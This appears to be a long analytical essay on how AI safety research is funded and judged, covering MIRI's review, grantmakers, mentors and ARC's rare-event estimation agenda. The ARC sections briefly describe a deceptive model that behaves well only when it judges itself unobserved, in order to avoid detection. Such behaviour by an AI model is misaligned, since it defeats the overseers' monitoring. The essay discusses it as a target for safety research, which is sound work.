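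MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. The academics came from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of them reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", because it was unpublished and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the whole agenda was supposed to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then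 spent a day comparing their impressions.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The notable exception was a paper on software that produces proofs, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The funder summarized the advisers' discussion of the results as a whole by saying that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years.

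The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support, but called this judgment "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the topics more deeply. It might equally be because people who spend years on a kind of problem tend to think it matters, and the review could not establish which explanation was right.

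MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence that it hadn't made progress. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 90% of the time if the agenda was making substantial progress and 95% of the time if it wasn't. Someone who starts out thinking progress is 50% likely should lower that to only 49% after reading an unimpressed review, but raise it to 67% after reading an enthusiastic one.

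Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It saw a case for any amount from zero up to that, and settled on $500,000. Its reasons had little to do with the reviewed papers. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field, and gave MIRI credit for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most others did. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. The sum was partly meant to signal that Open Philanthropy saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it, so it is not an estimate of the agenda's chance of success.

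MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were generally reasonable and mostly matched its advance predictions, which it had made with low confidence. It accepted that its explanations might be weak, but said the importance of the results might also be hard to judge from the papers alone.

A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special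 endorsement.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall, but wrote that it now found more convincing the claim that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is the argument for long shots, and a single expert's opinion had made it much stronger. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said that after two years it would probably want a stronger case for the agenda's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning research, or some other new benefit. The favourable review came before the two years were up, and Open Philanthropy presented it mainly as an answer to its doubts about technical quality.

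In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the recommendation of a separate committee (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2019). Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 decision relied on a test of whether the mathematics made any AI system safer, so the larger grants do not show that the first reviewers were wrong.

Interpretability funders face some of the same difficulties. Someone who can judge a proof may not know whether the theorem matters for safety, and funders may be unable to find enough people who can judge both. But unlike MIRI's reviewers, funders can ask a sceptic to test some of a theory's early predictions on a small network.

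### Language models as forecasters

Language models can read far more papers than any reviewer, so they might predict results better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this on pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. The two ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and the model had to predict which would do better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. The resulting system correctly picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

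Without this training, GPT-4.1 got 52% right, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they showed the model each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

The comparison with people used 45 pairs about language models. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers with relevant backgrounds, and five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. When the team picked the best expert on each topic after the fact, the experts' score rose to 27 pairs (60%). The test therefore gives stronger evidence that experts find this task very hard than that the system is much better at it.

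The experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea in a pair even when it was the one that failed, which is particularly relevant to judging mathematically ambitious agendas. The system made this mistake less often. It was right about 80% of the time when the more mathematical idea won and 74% of the time when it lost.

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one, so published papers are an unusual sample. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, whose experiments had taken other researchers an average of 103 hours per idea. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

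A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models with similar training could match or beat much larger ones without it. It took its outcomes from public leaderboards and covered only language tasks. It did not measure how much such a model would help researchers choose what to work on.

None of this evidence covers multi-year theoretical programmes. Wen and colleagues removed papers that were not mainly about performance, including those about "understanding", which is the purpose of most interpretability research. Their method also needs thousands of examples with an agreed winner. Arb Research counted only about 70 agendas in all of AI safety, and people still argue about which of them have succeeded. A trained forecaster might be more useful for a single step within an agenda, such as deciding which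 of two sparse autoencoder designs to train first, if researchers already agree on how to score them.

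## How funders and mentors choose

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred eight favourites and set a high bar for three others. Funders seldom rank research areas in public, so the list is a useful record of how one funder prioritised interpretability and theory relative to the other areas.

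### Where interpretability and theory fell

Six of the eight favourites were about testing how models misbehave or training them to stop. The other two used white-box methods, which look at a model's weights or activations. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. A longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explained what applicants in each area should include:

| Area | Treatment | What the funder wanted |
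|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box methods | Favourite | A comparison with the strongest black-box method for the same task |
| White-box estimates of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Test cases where brute-force sampling can reveal the right answer |
| Finding features | Ordinary | A specific weakness of sparse autoencoders for the project to address |
| Toy models | Ordinary | An unexplained behaviour of language models, or a small network likely to teach something new |
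| Theory of what training favours | Ordinary | Checks that real networks do not commonly violate the theory's claims |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | A plan to build at least a small working language model |
| New moonshots for superintelligence | High bar | A record of progress in a difficult field, and a strong case that the central problems are tractable |

Open Philanthropy preferred experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question. It made an exception for questions about every possible input, since nobody can test every input, and thought these questions might matter more as models improved. One of its favourite topics was therefore the fairly mathematical problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling. A black-box method had so far beaten the method based on activations, but researchers could measure the gap by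 testing both methods on events common enough to count.

Open Philanthropy welcomed work on toy models but preferred projects that would eventually apply their findings to language models. It worried that researchers might fit their tools too closely to one famous toy network and others like it, so it offered to pay for work on a wider range of them.

In the guide, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its high bar for new architectures and for conceptual work on AI risk. These topics had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to" their tractability, and Open Philanthropy might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It had the same worry about moonshots, and added that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. Unlike a poor record, a funder's lack of expertise isn't evidence against a topic, so an applicant rejected for that reason learns little about the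 idea. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew.

Applicants to Open Philanthropy began with a 300-word expression of interest, which is very little space to explain an unfamiliar theory, its next step and its use for safety. For a small grant, they would then probably need only a fuller plan and a short video call. For moonshots, Open Philanthropy would also consider paying for three or six months of planning, which gives applicants more room to explain their idea and the funder a natural point to stop.

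### Committees, champions and regrantors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more on panels. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of its Alignment Project, which drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans, budgets and theories of change (the steps from a research result to a safer outcome) before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

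About one application in eight passed the initial assessment, and six in ten of those received funding. Most rejections therefore came before the experts read a full proposal. This is sensible if reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, as the studies of medical grants suggest, but it disadvantages ideas that need a long explanation. Mathematical ambition did not by itself rule out a proposal. One award went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study a training method designed to follow a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale and check whether its predictability gives people any practical control over what a model learns.

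The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, leans towards funding a project when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral. Programme directors at ARPA-E can similarly overrule an average score. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund approved 19% of 825 applications over 11 months.

The fund had supported early work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers, including $40,000 every six months for Logan Smith. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, counted this work and similar research at Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who read a draft objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found the objection plausible but lacked the technical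 expertise to settle it. Both papers were already out by then, so such questions must be even harder for a grantmaker who has only a proposal.

The fund later raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability because other funders and employers had become interested. An applicant it turned down after that might have been funded under the earlier bar.

The funding platform Manifund gave individuals, called regrantors, budgets of at least $100,000 each to award on their own judgement, and could sometimes deliver the money within a week (Manifund, 2025). According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, its 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, or about $15,000 per grant. Regrantors publish their reasons, so outsiders can see far more of their thinking than of a panel's.

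The Survival and Flourishing Fund waits for applications, as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund mostly do. Manifund considers the Survival and Flourishing Fund slower than a regrantor but, because it has much more money, better suited to funding an established organisation's yearly budget. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, helped pay for the Alignment Project and ran its own call for proposals, SAFE-AI, which Open Philanthropy's guide recommended to people who wanted to estimate rare misbehaviour.

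### How much time a decision gets

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) gives a rough estimate that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell, who wrote it after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, expected this group to direct more than a billion dollars in 2026. Grantmakers cover many subjects and often have to defer to other people, so Hazell advises anyone who wants to spend six months on one research question to look for a different job. Hazell also regularly saw the team reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

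A recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million. Awarding $30 million in a year, in grants averaging $200,000, would mean making 150 grants. Hazell spent about a third of the job on other things, which would leave roughly 1,200 working hours a year, or eight per grant. If the grantmaker also reads four unsuccessful proposals for each successful one, the average falls to about an hour and a half per proposal. By comparison, Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

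Few AI safety grantmakers have been technical specialists. One critic guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who made such grants there, agreed that understaffing had held the work back for a year or two. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More specialists would therefore not have found many neglected agendas, at least not ones the team would have recognised as excellent.

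The technical team has since become a much larger operation, making more than $150 million in grants in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places on the team for fellows who would work as junior grantmakers and help lead investigations.

Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, a member of that team, who spends most of the job trying to get better proposals by writing calls for research, suggesting agendas to promising researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. The team therefore does much of its choosing before anyone applies, and a researcher whose agenda isn't on the list of 21 areas may never apply.

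### What mentors look for

Mentors decide about fewer people than funders do and get to know them much better. MATS, the largest mentoring programme in AI safety, pairs junior researchers with established ones and admits 4 to 7% of applicants, in cohorts of around 100. The core programme lasts ten weeks, with an optional extension of four months. MATS mainly selects people who fit what its mentors want to work on, so someone with a new agenda has to find a mentor who already likes it.

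Ten weeks is enough time to train some small networks and check whether a known quantity changes when a theory predicts it should, but rarely enough to develop the theory. A mentor who turns down the theoretical project may still think the theory is promising but want to protect the student from finishing without results.

Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS and a Manifund regrantor, thinks MATS is poorly suited to training what he calls "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He believes they need 12 to 24 months of training and that few employers in the field are looking for them. This was one reason he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that helps experienced academics from other fields apply their skills to AI safety. Its alumni include Adam Shai, who brought a branch of physics called computational mechanics to interpretability.

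Kidd's main reason for funding PIBBSS was that it supported basic research that would probably fail but might be critical in unusually bad situations. Kidd had three in mind: early AI systems don't help with alignment research, AI abilities jump suddenly, or the most powerful systems arrive later than expected, which would give slow research time to mature. Comparing the two programs alone, Kidd preferred the mix of projects at MATS, about half of which were applied. But AI companies and MATS already covered applied work, so additional funding might do more good at PIBBSS.

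The argument depends on how likely the bad situations are. Suppose they have a 20% chance of arising, and a basic research project has a 5% chance of being decisive if they do. Its overall chance is then 1%. An applied project with a 1% chance of being decisive in the other 80% of cases is slightly behind, at 0.8%. If the bad situations have only a 10% chance of arising, the applied project is ahead, at 0.9% to 0.5%. Few people could justify an estimate of 10% over 20%, or the reverse.

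Kidd also had doubts about PIBBSS, which seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability. Kidd thought this would be a mistake because the field needed a place for strange ideas. Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants and, being unsure how to evaluate speculative basic research, preferred to leave that to its experts. This added a third layer of trust, since Manifund's donors already trusted Manifund to choose regrantors and Manifund trusted Kidd to choose projects. Kidd gave only the minimum PIBBSS had asked for, partly to leave room for other donors to consider it.

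### Backing people instead of ideas

Manifund advises regrantors to "Fund people, not projects". It looks for regrantors with good taste, meaning a record of being right early about people and opportunities that others have undervalued. This approach makes the most sense when an idea is likely to change. Neuronpedia, for example, was originally a game when it received $2,500 in 2023. According to Manifund (2026), it later became open-source infrastructure that interpretability researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use. Its creators soon abandoned the game, so even a perfect review of it would not have covered what Neuronpedia became.

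Someone who has worked with an applicant also knows things a proposal leaves out, such as whether the applicant notices their own mistakes or gives up on a failing approach in time. A regrantor can act on that knowledge without first convincing a committee. In 2023 regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000 for six months of work. Bloom later released SAE Lens, a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders, and now leads work on model transparency at AISI.

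Manifund picked these successes afterwards, in an appeal for donations. It had backed about 200 projects by then, so a few would probably have done well even if its regrantors had ordinary judgement. It also measures success partly by how much money a project raises later. Its leading example is Timaeus, the group behind developmental interpretability. But Manifund thinks early public comments from Kidd and Evan Hubinger, another regrantor, probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Later grants are weak evidence that an endorsement was right if the endorsement helped to bring them in.

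Copied judgements cause a related problem. Suppose 20% of projects are good, and a regrantor is three times as likely to endorse a good project as a bad one. One endorsement raises the chance that a project is good to 43%, and three independent endorsements raise it to 87%. If the second and third regrantors only followed the first, the chance stays at 43%, though a donor who sees three names may feel much more confident than that.

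Regrantors' explanations suggest that real cases fall somewhere in between. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to the research group Lyptus, described the updated assessment behind a grant as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen, one of three regrantors who backed a project on the highly theoretical subject of acausal interactions, did so after hearing only positive things from several people he trusted. Asking around is reasonable when a subject has few experts, but three regrantors who do so may be relying on the opinions of the same few people.

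Grantmakers and research leaders often know each other socially. In *Criticism thread*, a discussion of Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had spent time in Berkeley described grantmakers and leaders of research organisations who shared friends, parties and offices. Manifund prefers what it calls local grants, which regrantors make within their own networks to people whom large funders have missed. Regrantors can easily miss people outside those networks. Manifund tries to compensate by choosing regrantors from different cities and specialities, but several of its 2025 regrantors had started out as its grantees. A mathematician who knows nobody in AI safety would probably do better with an open call such as AISI's, which attracted applicants from 466 institutions.

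Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field this small. When Kidd supported a project to assess the impact of AI safety organisations, he listed his own roles at several of them and, to reduce the conflict, paid only part of the cost. Larsen disclosed that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, did contract work with Larsen's employer, the AI Futures Project. In May 2025 three other regrantors gave $5,000 each to the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast that Larsen had worked on. A year later Neel Nanda gave about $19,000 to a project whose title, "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", suggests it came from his own group of students.

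The funding amounts were modest and the records are public. A mentor who funds a student knows the work better than an outsider could, but also has a reason to want it to succeed. The mentor can warn readers of this conflict of interest by disclosing it, but someone without a stake still has to look at the work.

### A proposal that raised nothing

Rejected proposals usually stay private, but Manifund publicly lists *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability*, by the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis, as "Not funded", with $0 raised. Ruthenis asked for between $22,500 for three months and $180,000 for two years.

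The Manifund proposal started from the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that any efficient mind will divide the world into roughly the same concepts. Ruthenis reasoned that if this is true, the divisions must exist in the world itself, and physics should explain them. Ruthenis suspected that the principle of stationary action, a basic law about the paths physical systems take, also favours a universe made of parts that interact only a little. Working this out would give a mathematical description of what a concept is. Researchers could then look for structures that match it in a network's weights, and use the resulting tools to edit the knowledge stored in an AI system or restrict what the system can do.

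A funder could favour the plan because it was cheap and took a different route from John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the best known in the area, so the two might fail for different reasons. Ruthenis had also won prizes in two alignment competitions and offered Wentworth as a reference. But Ruthenis had not yet formalised the central conjecture about physics, and every later step depended on it. Ruthenis promised to change direction quickly if the approach failed, but did not specify what failure would look like. Wentworth, the main reference, also already believed in natural abstractions.

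The record doesn't show which of these points mattered, or whether any regrantor read the proposal. The only comment is favourable, from a reader "consistently impressed" by Ruthenis's comments on LessWrong. Some people may have offered to contribute despite the $0 total, because donors on Manifund make conditional offers and keep their money if a project never becomes active. Others may have expected a larger funder to pay. The page shows that a proposal of this kind could fail to raise money despite a good reference and a low price, but it isn't evidence that an expert examined the mathematics and found it inadequate.

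In 2025 Ruthenis published a different plan, *Research Agenda*, which aimed to build a model of the world that people could read like a large computer program. The plan used data compression instead of physics to find the right concepts. Ruthenis expected only the Long-Term Future Fund to support it, and offered $5 to $100 to anyone who found an important flaw. Such bounties are a cheap way to get criticism from strangers, but these were too small to attract experts for the money alone.

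That November Larsen gave Ruthenis $40,000, about a year's living costs. Larsen thought the work would most likely not matter, because the agenda seemed very difficult. But it was "big if true", cheap and neglected, and most grantmakers would find it hard to assess. Larsen had also been impressed by Ruthenis's posts. A smaller donor on Manifund had talked to Ruthenis and liked the idea, but admitted to having "limited taste in theory research".

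The later grant does not show that rejecting the first proposal was a mistake, because the plan had changed, although the researcher and readers' good opinion of Ruthenis's writing had not. The research has not settled the matter either. In a later update on Manifund, Ruthenis was still working on the first of five steps, a mathematical definition of a well-structured model of the world, and gave a 50% chance of having the necessary theory within 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. Ruthenis reported very promising progress but said that no clear measure of it could exist at this stage. Anyone deciding whether to renew the grant before the theory is ready will have to rely largely on their trust in Ruthenis's judgement.

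## Tractability: whether the next step can be taken and checked

Ruthenis could report promising progress but had no clear way to measure it. Other agendas have given funders much more to inspect at the same age, even when their mathematics was just as ambitious.

A new proposal is easier to judge if it has four things. The first is an object defined precisely enough that two researchers applying the definition to the same network would get the same answer. Terms such as "explanation" and "concept" are too vague without such a definition. The second is a quantity that someone can compute. The average output of a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs is well defined, but finding it by brute force means running the network about 10^30 times. The third is a sub-problem that a few people could finish in months. The fourth is a possible result that would show the researchers they are wrong, because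 without one they may continue for years without noticing.

The project on a tiny network that sorts ten numbers has all four, and the proposed theorem about deception has none. Most real agendas have some of them, and an agenda can gain or lose them as it develops.

### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, develops heuristic arguments. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to formalize a habit of mathematicians. When mathematicians know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related, they multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. This default is called the presumption of independence, and anyone can overturn it by pointing out a connection between the events.

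The standard example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near a million has about a 7.2% chance of being prime. If one number being prime didn't affect the chance that the number two later is prime, the chance that both are prime would be 7.2% × 7.2%, or about 0.5%. Adding up such estimates for every number below a million gives roughly 6,250 pairs. But every prime above 2 is odd, so the number two later is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other links between the two numbers lower the chance, and together the known corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250. The true count is 8,169.

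The estimate came that close without a proof. A proof has to rule out every connection that might exist, but a heuristic argument uses only the ones people have noticed, so it can be badly wrong. For example, the same method predicts thousands of pairs of primes that differ by one if it leaves out the fact that one number in each pair is even, which makes 2 and 3 the only such pair.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes any mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. They listed six properties a sensible program would have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answer. They knew of no program with all six. They also expected valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse, so a single bad estimate would not show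 that a program was faulty.

### Why rare events defeat sampling

ARC wanted such estimates because an AI system might behave catastrophically on very few inputs. Suppose a model does so on one input in a billion. If it answers a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day on average. But a million random tests will find no failures 99.9% of the time, and they would almost certainly find none if the rate were one in a trillion. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, which would require about 100 billion tests.

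Knowledge of the model's structure could make the problem much easier. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of the agenda, gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 10^-18. Estimating it directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

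That estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If all three hold whenever the model classifies its situation as unobserved, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A useful method has to find such connections inside the network, and missing one would matter most in a deceptive model.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reduced this to a testable problem. The rare event was a small language model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The paper came two years after the founding one, and ARC described it as its first empirical paper. According to an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling. According to Open Philanthropy's guide, a black-box method had done even better.

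Other researchers could then work on the same problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from about 10^-5 down to 10^-9, and splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If an output has to pass nine successive thresholds and passes each one 10% of the time, its probability is one in a billion, but each 10% is easy to measure. The paper also introduces a way to score estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real danger while an overestimate causes false alarms. Researchers had not settled how to compare methods, even though the quantity was well defined.

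### A conjecture about coincidences

Heuristic arguments are of little use if networks can behave in surprising ways for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard and were judging their own arguments.

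In 2023 ARC stated the idea precisely as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Consider a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits that never gives two inputs the same output. About a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts any circuit where none do, given the right advice about the circuit's structure, but rejects almost all random circuits whatever advice it receives.

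According to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's belief in its agenda rests at least partly on the computational no-coincidence conjecture, although ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while by the time it published the statement. Outsiders could still make progress because the statement was exact. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which wide random networks have nearly independent outputs and proposed them as a setting for the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones if one further assumption holds.

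The conjecture gave ARC a defined object to study and some sub-problems that people could finish, but it did much less to show whether the agenda would work on real networks. A proof would establish that suitable advice exists, but a company with a trained model would also have to find it.

### Beating sampling

In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete aim, to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It conceded that it previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

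ARC's new conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a "mechanistic" estimator can match random sampling for every kind of network if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the estimate never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an argument that the average is 0 would include those 100 outputs but keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0 until there was a reason to change it.

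The first version of the principle allowed an explanation that simply contained the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring the same explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. It then solved several small cases, including the chance that a random point satisfies many random linear constraints and the chance that random settings satisfy a random logical formula.

In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) reported a larger result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In these simple networks, every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative totals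 into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, calculus gives its average output as 0.399. The algorithm makes estimates like this for one layer, uses the weights to work out the totals in the next layer, and continues to the end.

Later totals are correlated and do not exactly follow bell curves. The algorithm therefore also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe spread, correlation and departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the layers are wide enough.

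Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm can reach a given high accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling, for a fixed number of layers with *n* neurons each, once *n* is large. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, ARC's algorithms often did worse than sampling because nobody had tried hard to make the code fast.

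The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate another, using their estimates in place of sampled data. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

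ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares estimation for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the simplest case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. Random networks are the simplest case, or part of it, because every network has random weights before training. The next step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and the current algorithm would miss them.

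ARC then asked the public to improve on its work. When it announced the contest, it admitted that its methods broke down as networks got deeper, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. The first main round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. A participant's review, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that one of ARC's own algorithms was 46 times better than sampling on networks with four layers, but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, on networks with 32. Some teams gave such algorithms a smaller role, including one that used them to correct sampling errors and improved its results 2.4-fold.

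For the second round, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. That is reasonable for a contest meant to improve those methods, but anyone using the contest to judge the agenda should count both rounds, because companies build deep networks as well as wide ones. The first round also does not clearly show that ARC's approach lost, because the teams at the top of the leaderboard had not published how their entries worked.

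### The obstacles ARC's researchers named

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that its full plan would succeed. ARC supported the decision to write about the plan's problems. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi admits to never having fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking. A grantmaker who spent a few hours on the agenda would presumably not have understood their thinking any better.

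Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that a network picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains it further. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves well when asked" without further explanation, they will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. ARC had no way to tell which facts could be accepted like this. It also didn't know how to focus a search for explanations on what matters. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and a search that rewarded deeper explanations could waste effort rediscovering gravity.

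A commenter who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational, including how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. It accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers the simplest ones. Researchers should then be able to answer typical questions about a network using one explanation about as large as the network itself, so they no longer have to decide which behaviour to explain first. The commenter acknowledged that this made the agenda look much more ambitious, but thought the new answers were easier to prove wrong. Matolcsi no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

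*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, lists further gaps. ARC has spent very little time on real-world data. Nobody there can spell out how to detect when a model has produced a good result for the wrong reasons, though such detection was once central to the plan. Most importantly, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case in which its estimator must account for structure in a network. The researcher thinks that good toy examples would be a big advance and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

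Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the bet fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

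In 2023, a careful reader of the 2022 paper would have found excellent examples but no working estimator and no test that the agenda could fail. Someone could always explain away a wrong estimate by saying that the right argument was still missing. The reader would have doubted that ARC could soon build a general estimator, and Matolcsi reports that ARC later set this project aside.

But the reader might also have dismissed the part that worked. An appendix to the 2022 paper already described the basic algorithm behind the 2026 result. ARC says it would not have found the details that made the algorithm accurate if it had not started trying to beat sampling. A funder in 2023 could have asked, without understanding cumulants, which existing method ARC's estimates should beat and on what kind of network.

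### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research had a test from the beginning. In December 2022 it published causal scrubbing, a method for checking whether an explanation of a network is right. Researchers change everything inside the network that should not matter if the explanation is correct, then see whether the network still performs well.

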